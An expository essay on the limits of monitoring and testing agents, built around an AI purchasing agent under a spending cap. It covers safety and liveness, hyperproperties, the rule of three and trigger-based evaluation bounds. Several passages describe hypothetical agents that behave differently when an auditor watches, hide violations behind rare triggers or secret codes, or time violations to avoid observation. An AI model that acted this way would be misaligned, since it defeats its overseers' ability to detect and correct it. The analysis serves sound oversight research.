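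An observer who knows the chain may not need to read every entry. Grigore and Kiefer (2018), in *Selective Monitoring*, asked how many entries a monitor can skip while reaching a verdict as often as one that reads them all. Suppose each purchase produces four log entries: a request, a quote, an order and a delivery. Only the quote shows whether the price is above the £10,000 cap, and the agent always orders at the quoted price. A monitor can skip the request, read the quote and stop, reading one entry instead of two. If it also skips the quote, it cannot tell from later entries whether the agent kept to the cap.

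In this example, each type of entry identifies the current state of the chain. Grigore and Kiefer call such chains *non-hidden* and show that procrastination works best for them. The monitor skips entries until skipping one more could prevent it from reaching a verdict, and then reads one. Grigore and Kiefer's method for deciding when to read runs in polynomial time. It uses only which steps are possible, so errors in their exact probabilities don't affect it. For chains in general, no algorithm can decide whether the average number of readings can be brought below three, even if reading every entry would almost surely lead to a verdict.

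Grigore and Kiefer tested their method on 11 open-source Java projects. The rule was that a program, after requesting an item from a list, must check whether another exists before requesting the next. In more than 90% of cases, analysis of the code settled whether the program followed the rule, without any monitoring. In the rest, the best selective monitor needed on average about half as many readings as a monitor that read every entry until it reached a verdict, with project medians ranging from 41% to 66%. Grigore and Kiefer calculated these averages from models of the code with randomly drawn probabilities, rather than by running the programs, so the averages show the reduction in readings only if the models are correct.

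### When the model is wrong

All these results assume that the observer has a correct model of the system. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, whose model is accurate, from grey-box systems, whose model leaves out or simplifies some details, and black-box systems, for which no reliable model exists. Even a heating system took Sampath and her co-authors considerable effort to model. They described how the controller, valve and pump could fail and how each would then behave, and they allowed for faulty sensors.

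An incorrect model can fit every observation. In the standing-order example, the observer assumed that each month the company pays off half its debt and the agent cuts the order by 10%. Suppose the company actually pays off 10% and the agent halves the order. With a March delivery of £4,000, the debt again goes from £20,000 to £22,000, then to £21,800, and matches the original example in every later month. The observer would wrongly conclude that the delivery was worth £12,000 and accuse the agent of breaking a cap it had kept. A record of the company's payments would reveal the mistake.

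The two models of the phone call also permit exactly the same records: any number of logged orders, with at most one unmatched invoice among them. No log can rule out one model without ruling out the other, so the observer has to learn about the deadline some other way, perhaps from A's contract. If the observer wrongly assumes a deadline, three ordinary orders will seem to rule out an earlier call that A never billed. If the model omits clerical errors at A, a mistaken invoice will seem to prove a call that never happened.

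A model that includes too many traces is safer than one that includes too few. If the model includes every trace that can really occur, then any verdict that holds for all the traces compatible with the record also holds for the real one. Extra, impossible traces only leave the observer uncertain more often, whereas a missing trace can lead the observer to a confident but false verdict.

A log can sometimes show that the observer's model leaves out something the agent can do. Suppose the agent can raise the amount of an order after the quote, and this adds an amendment to the log. If the observer's Markov chain does not allow for amendments, anyone who reads the whole log will see that the chain is wrong. A selective monitor that stops reading after the quote will miss both the larger order and the evidence against its model.

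## Claims that a record can refute but not verify

Even a monitor that captures every action can only show what has happened so far. For a single month, a complete log of the purchasing agent's 100 orders is enough to determine whether the agent kept to the £10,000 cap. But if the company leaves the agent running with no end date, the trace is infinitely long, and the observer only ever has a finite first part of it.

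One £12,000 order refutes the claim that the agent never exceeds the cap, but no finite record verifies it, because the next order might be for £12,000. The reverse is true of the claim that the agent will eventually order from B. One such order verifies it, but no finite record refutes it, because the agent may still order from B later.

Suppose staff send the agent complaints about late deliveries. No finite record can verify or refute the claim that the agent eventually answers every complaint, because the agent may still answer those open today and may ignore one that arrives tomorrow.

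### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) gave the standard account of these differences. It treats a property as a set of infinite traces, so an allowed set of traces is a property. A *safety property* is one that the agent can break only at some identifiable moment, after which no continuation can undo the violation. The cap is a safety property. So is the supplier limit, because the 61st order to A in a month breaks it whatever the agent does next. A complete record therefore reveals every violation of a safety property.

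A *liveness property* is one that the agent can still satisfy after any finite record, so no record refutes it. The claims about B and about complaints are both liveness properties, but a record can verify only the claim about B, because a single order makes it true, while the claim about complaints may require infinitely many answers. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, uses the term *co-safety* for properties that a finite record always verifies if they are true.

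Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be any property, and let S be the set of traces that never reach a point where P is impossible. S contains P, and it is a safety property because every trace outside it reaches such a point. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside S. Any trace in both S and L must then be in P.

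The remaining step is to show that L is a liveness property. If some continuation of any given finite record belongs to P, that continuation also belongs to L. If none does, P has become impossible, so every continuation lies outside S and therefore belongs to L.

The set S captures everything about P that a record can refute. If the claim is that the agent never breaks the cap and eventually answers every complaint, S is the set of traces that keep to the cap. A record can refute the claim by showing an order above £10,000, but not by showing unanswered complaints.

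### What a monitor can enforce

Some monitors also intervene. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. These monitors can take earlier steps into account. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor blocks any message that a program tries to send after reading a file.

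Schneider proved that mechanisms that monitor a single run as it happens can enforce only safety properties. The rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself, because the mechanism has no access to other runs. The mechanism also has no access to later steps. If stopping now would leave the rule broken, it cannot let the agent continue, because the run might end before the agent puts things right. It must also reject a forbidden run after a finite time.

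A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Schneider's example is the rule that no user may wait forever for a resource, which becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time. If the purchasing agent must answer each complaint within 14 days, a complaint still open on day 15 refutes the claim that it follows the rule. However, adding a deadline makes the rule stricter, so an agent that answers every complaint after 20 days breaks it but satisfies the rule without a deadline.

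Schneider adds that these mechanisms can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, a filter that can only block the agent's actions can detect that the agent missed the deadline for answering a complaint, but it can't make the agent answer in time.

### When watching can still settle something

No record can verify the claim that the agent breaks the cap exactly once, even if the claim is true. If the agent never breaks the cap, the claim is false, but no record can refute it. Watching may still be worthwhile, because a second violation would refute the claim. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, make the same point about the claim that there are exactly 37 elementary particles, which the discovery of a 38th would refute.

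*PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification Via Testers* (Pnueli and Zaks, 2006) was the first paper to define *monitorability* formally, according to Bauer. A claim is monitorable after a given record if some finite continuation would verify or refute it. Bauer calls a claim monitorable without qualification if this holds after every finite record. The claim that the agent breaks the cap exactly once is monitorable, since two further violations would always refute it. The claim that the agent eventually answers every complaint is not monitorable.

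A claim can also stop being monitorable partway through a run. Suppose the claim is that the agent places its first order with A and then orders from B infinitely often. A first order to B refutes the claim at once, but after a first order to A, no further record can settle it. Bauer proved that testing whether a claim is monitorable is PSPACE-complete when the claim is a formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of events. A fast test that works for every formula is therefore very unlikely.

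Even a monitorable claim may never receive a verdict. If the agent always keeps to the cap, the verdict on the claim that it never breaks the cap remains "?" for ever. Definitions of monitorability also differ. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example of a system that must never fail and must eventually succeed. This requirement is monitorable in Pnueli and Zaks's sense, since a failure at any time would refute it. Stricter definitions, including Schneider's, exclude it because a system could also violate it by running for ever without failing or succeeding, which no finite record can show. Anyone who relies on a monitoring tool should therefore check whether it will detect every violation or only some.

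### Open and closed sets

The difficulty with the cap is an old one. In the second century, Sextus Empiricus argued that particular cases cannot establish a general claim, because nobody can examine them all and an unexamined one may contradict it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly and others have used topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits, to work out exactly which claims face this problem.

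In Schulte and Juhl's version, a trace t is a *limit point* of a claim if, however much of t the observer has seen, some trace that begins the same way makes the claim true. A claim is *closed* if it is true of all its limit points, and *open* if its negation is closed. Their theorem is that a claim is closed if and only if, whenever it is false, some finite record refutes it.

To prove this, suppose that a claim is false of one of its limit points. If the agent produces that trace, the claim is false, but at every stage some continuation would still make it true, so no record refutes it. Now suppose that the claim is true of all its limit points. Then any trace that makes it false is not a limit point, so at some stage no continuation can make the claim true, and the record up to that stage refutes it. Applying the same argument to the negation shows that a claim is open if and only if,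 whenever it is true, some record verifies it.

For example, if every order is for £8,000, the trace is a limit point of the claim that the agent will eventually break the cap, because the next order could always break it. The claim is false of this trace and is therefore not closed. Alpern and Schneider use the same topology, in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which have every trace as a limit point.

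Topology also provides rules for combining claims. As *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) explains, joining any number of refutable claims with "and" produces another refutable claim, but joining them with "or" is guaranteed to do so only if there are finitely many. For example, for each k, a record can refute the claim that the agent never breaks the cap after month k. Joining these claims with "or" for every k produces the claim that the agent breaks the cap in only finitely many months, which no record can refute or verify.

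An observer can sometimes reach the truth without being certain of it. Suppose someone starts out believing that the agent will always keep to the cap, and permanently drops that belief if they see a violation. Their belief will eventually be correct and stay correct, but if the agent does always keep to the cap, they will never be certain of it.

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a weaker form of this success "verification in the limit". An observer can verify in this sense that an agent neglects a complaint by always naming the oldest one still open. If the agent never answers some complaint, the observer will eventually name one that stays open and never have to change the answer. If the agent answers every complaint, the observer will eventually have to drop each one it names.

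No method can do the same for the claim that the agent answers every complaint. Suppose some method settled on the output "all answered" exactly when the claim was true. An agent could answer promptly until the method output "all answered", then leave one complaint open until the output changed. The output would have to change eventually, because the claim would be false if the complaint stayed open for ever. The agent could then answer the complaint and start again. If it repeated this for ever, it would answer every complaint, but the method would never settle.

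### Violation rates

A claim about the violation rate concerns the agent's policy rather than a single trace. If each order has some chance of breaking the cap and some chance of keeping to it, any finite pattern of violations is possible. No record can rule out such a rate with certainty, so Genin and Kelly allow a small chance of error. They count a claim as statistically verifiable if, for every error tolerance α above zero, there is a method that meets two conditions:

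- If the claim is false, the method has at most an α chance of concluding that it is true, at every sample size.
- If the claim is true, the chance that the method reaches this conclusion approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Genin and Kelly proved that, under a mild condition on the possible samples, the statistically verifiable claims are exactly the open sets in the *weak topology*. Roughly, two probability distributions are close in this topology if they give similar probabilities to the outcomes an observer can distinguish.

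Suppose each order independently breaks the cap with the same probability p. A claim about p is open if, whenever it is true of one value, it is also true of all values close enough to that value. "The violation rate is below 1%" is open, because if a rate is below 1%, so are all rates close enough to it. "The violation rate is exactly zero" is not open, because there are positive rates as close to zero as we like.

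We can also show directly that no method verifies a rate of exactly zero. Suppose a method examines n orders and, when the true rate is zero, concludes "zero" with probability β. With a true rate of zero the record is always clean, so β is the probability that the method concludes "zero" from a clean record. If the true rate is instead a small positive number ε, the record is clean with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The method then wrongly concludes "zero" with probability at least

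β(1 − ε)ⁿ.

As ε shrinks towards zero, this expression approaches β, so if the chance of error must never exceed 5%, β cannot exceed 5% either. However many orders the method examines, it will recognise a perfect agent at most 5% of the time.

The claim that the rate is below 1% avoids this problem. An observer can conclude that it is true only when there are so few violations that a rate of 1% or more would produce that few at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, the observed share of violations will settle near 0.5% as the sample grows, and the chance of reaching the correct conclusion will approach 1. The number of orders needed depends on how far the true rate is below 1%.

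If an agent's violation rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record over 1,000 orders would be less than 1 in 20,000. If the rate were one in a billion, the chance would be about 99.9999%. Such a record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1%, but it barely helps to distinguish one in a billion from zero.

One genuine violation can still refute the claim that a rate is exactly zero. That refutation could itself be mistaken, because a clerk or computer may have recorded the wrong amount. Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, point out that repeated checks can reduce such errors but never remove them. They argue that inferences with a controllable chance of error should count as nearly deductive. Inferring a rate of exactly zero from a clean record does not qualify, because the chance of being wrong has no useful bound.

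The exact definition of statistical refutation makes little difference to which claims are refutable. Some standard tests become less likely to reject a false claim as the sample grows, so a larger follow-up study could be less likely to confirm a correct result. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* considers a stricter definition, under which a larger sample may reduce the chance of a correct rejection by no more than a chosen tolerance, and the same claims remain refutable.

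In *Confirming the Null*, Dale (2024) asks which claims data could ever confirm, even if the data would not always confirm them when they are true. He counts a claim as confirmed if it is true of every value in a confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value with at least a chosen probability. The claim that a rate is at most 1% can pass this test when the true rate is 0.2%. But it is not statistically verifiable in Genin and Kelly's sense, because no method can reliably confirm it when the rate is exactly 1%. The claim that the rate is exactly zero fails even Dale's test, because the interval always includes some positive rates.

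A Bayesian might object that clean records can make a rate of exactly zero very probable, but that result depends mostly on assuming beforehand that tiny positive rates are improbable. Dale discusses a reply of this kind, in which Frick assigns the exact value some probability before any data arrive. Suppose an observer gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean orders, the odds in favour of zero are about 1,000 to 1. If the observer instead puts the other half on a rate of one in a million, the same record leaves the odds at about 1.001 to 1.

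### Claims that compare runs

Safety and liveness properties apply to each run separately, but some rules apply to a system's runs as a group. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a limit on a system's mean response time across all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if the other runs are fast, so we cannot judge it alone. Such a rule specifies which systems are permitted rather than which runs. If we describe each system by the set of traces it can produce, the rule is a set of sets of traces, which Clarkson and Schneider call a *hyperproperty*.

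The auditor rule is also a hyperproperty. It resembles *noninterference*, a security rule under which removing the commands of users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance see. Similarly, removing the auditor must not change the purchasing agent's choices.

If an agent makes no random choices, two runs can refute the claim that it follows the auditor rule, provided that it receives the same inputs in both, except that an auditor reads the log in only one, and acts differently. Suppose that in both runs A quotes £4,000 for a part and B quotes £4,200, and the agent orders from B when the auditor is reading and from A otherwise. Neither run alone refutes the claim, because an agent that always chose B, or always chose A, could follow the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if every violation shows up in a set of at most k runs, so for this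 agent the auditor rule is a 2-safety property.

No number of matching pairs can verify the rule, because the agent may act differently after a history that none of them contains. Even one matching pair may be hard to obtain. A company can restart a program from the same state and repeat its inputs, but a human buyer will remember the first run.

If the agent chooses at random, one pair is not enough to refute the rule either. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose a supplier follows the rule, yet its choices will differ in half of all matching pairs. The observer needs many runs with the auditor reading and many without, with otherwise identical inputs. Enough runs can refute the claim that the agent is equally likely to choose a given supplier in both cases, but they cannot verify it, because they cannot show that the difference in probability is exactly zero. They can verify that the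 difference is less than one percentage point, if that is true, but only for the inputs in the sample.

Hyperproperties also differ from the cap in that an agent can come to violate one just by losing some of its possible runs. If every run an agent can produce satisfies the cap, removing some of those runs cannot make it break the cap. Suppose, however, that an agent can order from either supplier whether or not an auditor is reading. If its program is changed so that it can order only from B when the auditor is reading and only from A otherwise, it now breaks the auditor rule, even though every run it can still produce was possible before.

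A weaker version of the rule might require only that any action the agent could take with the auditor present is one it could also take with the auditor absent. No finite set of runs can refute the claim that an agent follows this version. Even if the agent has never ordered from B in the auditor's absence, it might do so in the next run. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a rule with a similar structure, *generalised noninterference*, which requires that for any two runs of a system, a third must also exist.

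The company could instead enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs. Schneider notes that mechanisms for preventing information leaks do this. For example, a filter could block every message from which the agent could learn whether an auditor is reading. If the filter removes all such information, the agent's choices cannot depend on whether an auditor is reading. But the company must first identify every source of that information, and the agent may respond to one the company has overlooked.

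## How much observation bounds a rare violation

A clean record can't show that a violation rate is exactly zero, but it can put a ceiling on the rate. Suppose the purchasing agent has the same probability p of breaking the £10,000 cap on every order, and an observer with a complete log has seen n orders without a violation. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the observer rules out every p that makes this probability less than 5%, the highest value left satisfies

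(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean orders, which take the agent 30 months, the ceiling is 0.1%. At that rate, an agent would break the cap three times on average in its next 3,000 orders and have nearly a 10% chance of breaking it in any given month.

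The 95% ceiling of 3/n has at most a 5% chance of falling below the true rate. Cutting this chance to 1% raises the ceiling to about 4.6/n, because ln 100 is about 4.6. A single violation in the record has a similar effect, raising the 95% ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of n clean orders, which is valid only if the orders are independent. Suppose the company updates the agent's software every month, and a bad update makes the agent break the cap at least once that month. If the agent never breaks it otherwise, the 3,000 orders contain only 30 independent trials, one per update. The observer can conclude only that at most about 10% of updates are bad.

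The rule also assumes that p stays the same, so the ceiling doesn't apply to months when the company needs more expensive goods, to a new version of the agent, or to an agent that times its violations to avoid observation.

### The cost of a very low rate

If the company can tolerate only one violation in a million orders, the rule of three requires 3 million clean orders. At 100 orders a month, that would take 2,500 years.

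Engineers met this problem when they began to rely on software in aircraft. A common requirement for critical systems is less than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

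Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as much running time, with no failures at all.

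Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayes' rule. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ. If an observer initially treats all values of λ alike and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer should expect a 50:50 chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of clean testing. The same starting point also reproduces the rule of three, because it gives a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, that λ exceeds 3/t₀.

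An observer with good prior reasons to trust the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants the system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer must essentially believe it has that chance before the test begins. A developer's good history rarely justifies such a belief. If each of the developer's last ten products met the requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about the developer, the probability that the next one will meet it is 11/12.

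Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid the long test. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

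The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing whether failures are independent raises the original problem again when the programs are highly reliable. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. Independence would make joint failures hundreds of times rarer than that, but a century of testing would probably show no joint failures and so seem to support independence.

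Faster testing helps in some cases. A company could run a copy of the purchasing agent on 3 million simulated orders in days or weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and concluded that doubts about the test itself then become more important. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator's checking program misses every violation, a clean record of any length leaves that chance at 1% or more.

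The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars on public roads. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In a report for RAND, a research organisation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate for human drivers. It would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour (Kalra and Paddock 2016, quoted in Smith 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*).

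A car that is at least as safe as a human driver can easily fail this test. If it is exactly as safe, it has only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death, and if it is twice as safe, the chance is about 22%. Less severe outcomes are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher.

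### When use differs from testing

Even a very long test puts a ceiling only on the rate under test conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an estimate can be when conditions change. The paper considers an AI model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. Three numbers describe the problem:

- ε is the largest share of test inputs that are triggers.
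- δ is the smallest share of inputs in actual use that are triggers.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, where every loss lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose one purchasing agent always keeps to the cap, while another breaks it whenever a supplier quotes in dollars. Dollar quotes make up one in 10,000 test orders. The company then opens an American office, and dollar quotes make up 30% of real orders. If a violation counts as a loss of 1 and any other order as 0, then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.3 and L = 1. The violation rate on real orders is 0 for the safe agent and 0.3 for the unsafe one.

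A tester watches one of these agents handle m = 1,000 test orders. The probability that none of the orders has a dollar quote is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If none does, the record is the same for either agent, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. If that estimate is below 0.15, it is wrong by more than 0.15 for the unsafe agent. Otherwise, it is wrong by at least 0.15 for the safe agent.

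If the two agents are equally likely at the start, a tester with an uninformative record has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of 0.15. The expected error is therefore at least 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.905, or about 0.068. In general, no method of estimation can keep its expected error for both agents below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is a *two-point argument*, because it requires only two agents that produce similar records but have different risks. The result also holds with δL/2 in place of δL/4. Any estimate r is off by r for the safe agent and by at least 0.3 − r for the unsafe one, so the two errors average at least 0.15 whenever the records match. Using δL/2 raises the minimum in this example from 0.068 to about 0.136.

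By the rule of three, 1,000 orders without a violation give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate in testing. The unsafe agent's rate in testing is 0.01%, which is within that limit, but its rate in use is 30%. More testing eventually helps, because after 30,000 orders the tester has a 95% chance of having seen a dollar quote, and Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.004.

The shift can occur without any attempt to deceive the tester. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested in little snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

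The first bound applies to testers who take inputs as they come. A tester who thinks of foreign currencies can simply ask for a dollar quote. For testers who choose each input in the light of earlier results, Srivastava proves a weaker bound,

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof places the triggers at random, so any input the tester chooses has probability ε of being a trigger. But inputs in actual use then have that probability too, so the average difference in risk between the safe and unsafe models is only εL, not δL. In the dollar example, the bound is about 0.00002. The proof therefore doesn't show that a tester who chooses inputs well would miss a trigger that is common in use.

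Srivastava also considers a *probe*, a procedure that inspects the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. The quality of the probe is γ, the probability of recognising a trigger plus the probability of recognising a non-trigger, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. The paper claims that a tester can estimate the risk in use to within d, with a probability of failure of at most η, from

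18 ln(12/η) / (γ²d²)

inputs from actual use and as many from testing. For a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.9. An estimate within 0.05, with a 5% chance of failure, then takes about 48,700 inputs of each kind.

Unlike the first bound, this result assumes that the tester has a sample of inputs from actual use. If the tester can also recognise violations in that sample, no probe is necessary, because the average over about 740 real orders is equally accurate. A probe is useful if violations are hard to recognise, but the paper's proof contains an error. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes does not recover the true average losses. In the dollar example, the estimate settles near 0.26 instead of 0.30 as the tester collects more inputs, even if every input comes from actual use.

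### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far use only whether each run contained a violation. An observer who can repeat a run many times can also estimate how likely a violation is. Suppose an AI purchasing agent breaks the cap once in a million attempts at one order and once in 10,000 attempts at another. A single attempt at each would almost certainly show no violation, but the second order is a hundred times more likely to produce one. If the risk rises in a regular way from ordinary orders to the most dangerous ones, the observer may be able to forecast violations that no test has produced.

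Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a forecast for language models, AI systems that generate text. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific answer, by calculating its probability directly from the model. They then convert it into a score,

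ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, queries become ten times rarer and the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third, to about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A developer who expects 100,000 queries should therefore expect the worst of them to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even if the behaviour never appeared in a test that sampled one answer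 to each of 1,000 queries.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the *Gumbel* family. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve as their training grows. That analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel family, but it does not show that the risk of a particular behaviour must follow it.

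The forecasts were tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each forecast used a small sample of queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

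The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, then the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2 powers of ten with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The experiment covered only topics on which none of 100 sampled queries had reached one half.

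The largest extrapolations in these experiments covered a factor of about a thousand. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, since that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1993 because they saw little reason to believe that a model accurate at moderate failure rates is also accurate at extremely low ones, where nobody can test it.

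A rare trigger can make the forecast fail. Suppose the agent's elicitation probability is tiny for every order in pounds and 1 for every order in dollars, and that dollar orders make up one in 10,000 both in testing and in use. A test of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance of including no dollar orders. The ten highest scores then all come from orders in pounds, and the line through them contains no information about dollars. The forecast therefore works only if dangerous queries continue the pattern of the most dangerous ones in the test. Test queries and real queries must also come from the same distribution, so Srivastava's bound still applies. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

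*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% of these 7,725 queries to testing and 70% to simulated use. The paper concludes that risk estimates for individual queries can be used to model the risk from unseen ones. But a random split almost always puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets, and the simulated-use set is only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works for new kinds of request or much larger numbers of queries.

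Jones and colleagues suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during use, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. For example, a company could run a copy of its purchasing agent several times on each new quote before the agent places an order. The company would then discover the fault at the first dollar quote, before the agent had spent any money on that order.

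## What chosen tests can separate

An observer who can choose the agent's inputs can test a case directly instead of waiting for it to occur. The March log contained no quote above £10,000, so it could not show whether the purchasing agent had the cap built in. A tester can find out the same day by sending the agent a £12,000 quote. But a tester sees only finitely many responses and has to choose which inputs to try.

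Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, which the tester cannot see. In the version most testers now use, the current state and the input together determine both the output and the next state. An agent with finite memory that makes no random choices is such a machine.

### What Moore proved

Moore proved that for any finite test a machine passes, some different machine would also pass. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short argument for this. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and differently afterwards. For example, a purchasing agent would need only a 20-bit counter to decline a million overpriced quotes in a row and accept the next one.

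A tester who knows how many states the machine has can limit the length of the tests needed to tell two states apart. Moore showed that if two states of a machine with n states can be told apart at all, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will do it.

To see why, suppose we group the states so that two states share a group if no sequence of up to k inputs makes them respond differently. With k = 1 there are at least two groups, unless all the states behave alike forever. Raising k by one either splits at least one group or changes nothing. Once a step changes nothing, no later step can change anything, because a longer sequence separates two states in the same group only if its first input leads them to states that the rest of the sequence separates. Every step until then adds at least one group. Since n states form at most n groups, no group splits after k = n − 1.

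The same bound applies to two separate agents, because we can treat them as one machine with two possible starting states. If one has n states and the other has m, and they ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs.

Moore also found that one test can erase the information another test needs. Suppose the purchasing agent starts the month loyal to A, loyal to B or neutral. A loyal agent buys from its favourite even at a slightly higher price, a neutral agent buys from the cheaper supplier, and either becomes loyal to whichever supplier it last used. If the tester makes A slightly more expensive, only an agent loyal to A will buy from A. An agent that buys from B might have been neutral or loyal to B, but it is now loyal to B, so no later test can reveal which it was. Making B more expensive first would likewise leave neutral agents and agents loyal to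 A indistinguishable. A test can separate any two of the starting states, but no single run is guaranteed to identify which of the three the agent started in. A tester with two copies of the agent in the same state can identify it by making A more expensive for one copy and B more expensive for the other.

### The combination lock

Moore's bound limits the length of a revealing sequence, but finding that sequence can take far longer than running it, as Moore illustrated with a combination lock.

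Suppose every test input is a £12,000 quote whose reference number ends in a digit from 0 to 9. An honest agent declines every quote. A rigged agent does the same, except that it accepts a quote when the final digits of that quote and the three before it form a secret code. The honest agent needs one state. The rigged agent needs four, to track whether none, one, two or three digits of the code are in place. By Moore's bound, some sequence of at most 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 inputs separates the two agents, and the code is such a sequence. But there are 10,000 possible codes, and a tester who doesn't know the right one may have to try them all.

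Choosing the order of attempts cleverly hardly helps, because every wrong code is refused in the same way, so each failure rules out only the code just tried. The tester can save some effort by overlapping the attempts. A well-chosen sequence of 10,003 digits contains every four-digit code, whereas entering the codes separately takes 40,000 digits. But each extra digit in the code multiplies the number of codes by ten while adding only one state to the agent. With a 12-digit code, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts a second needs about 32 years to try them all.

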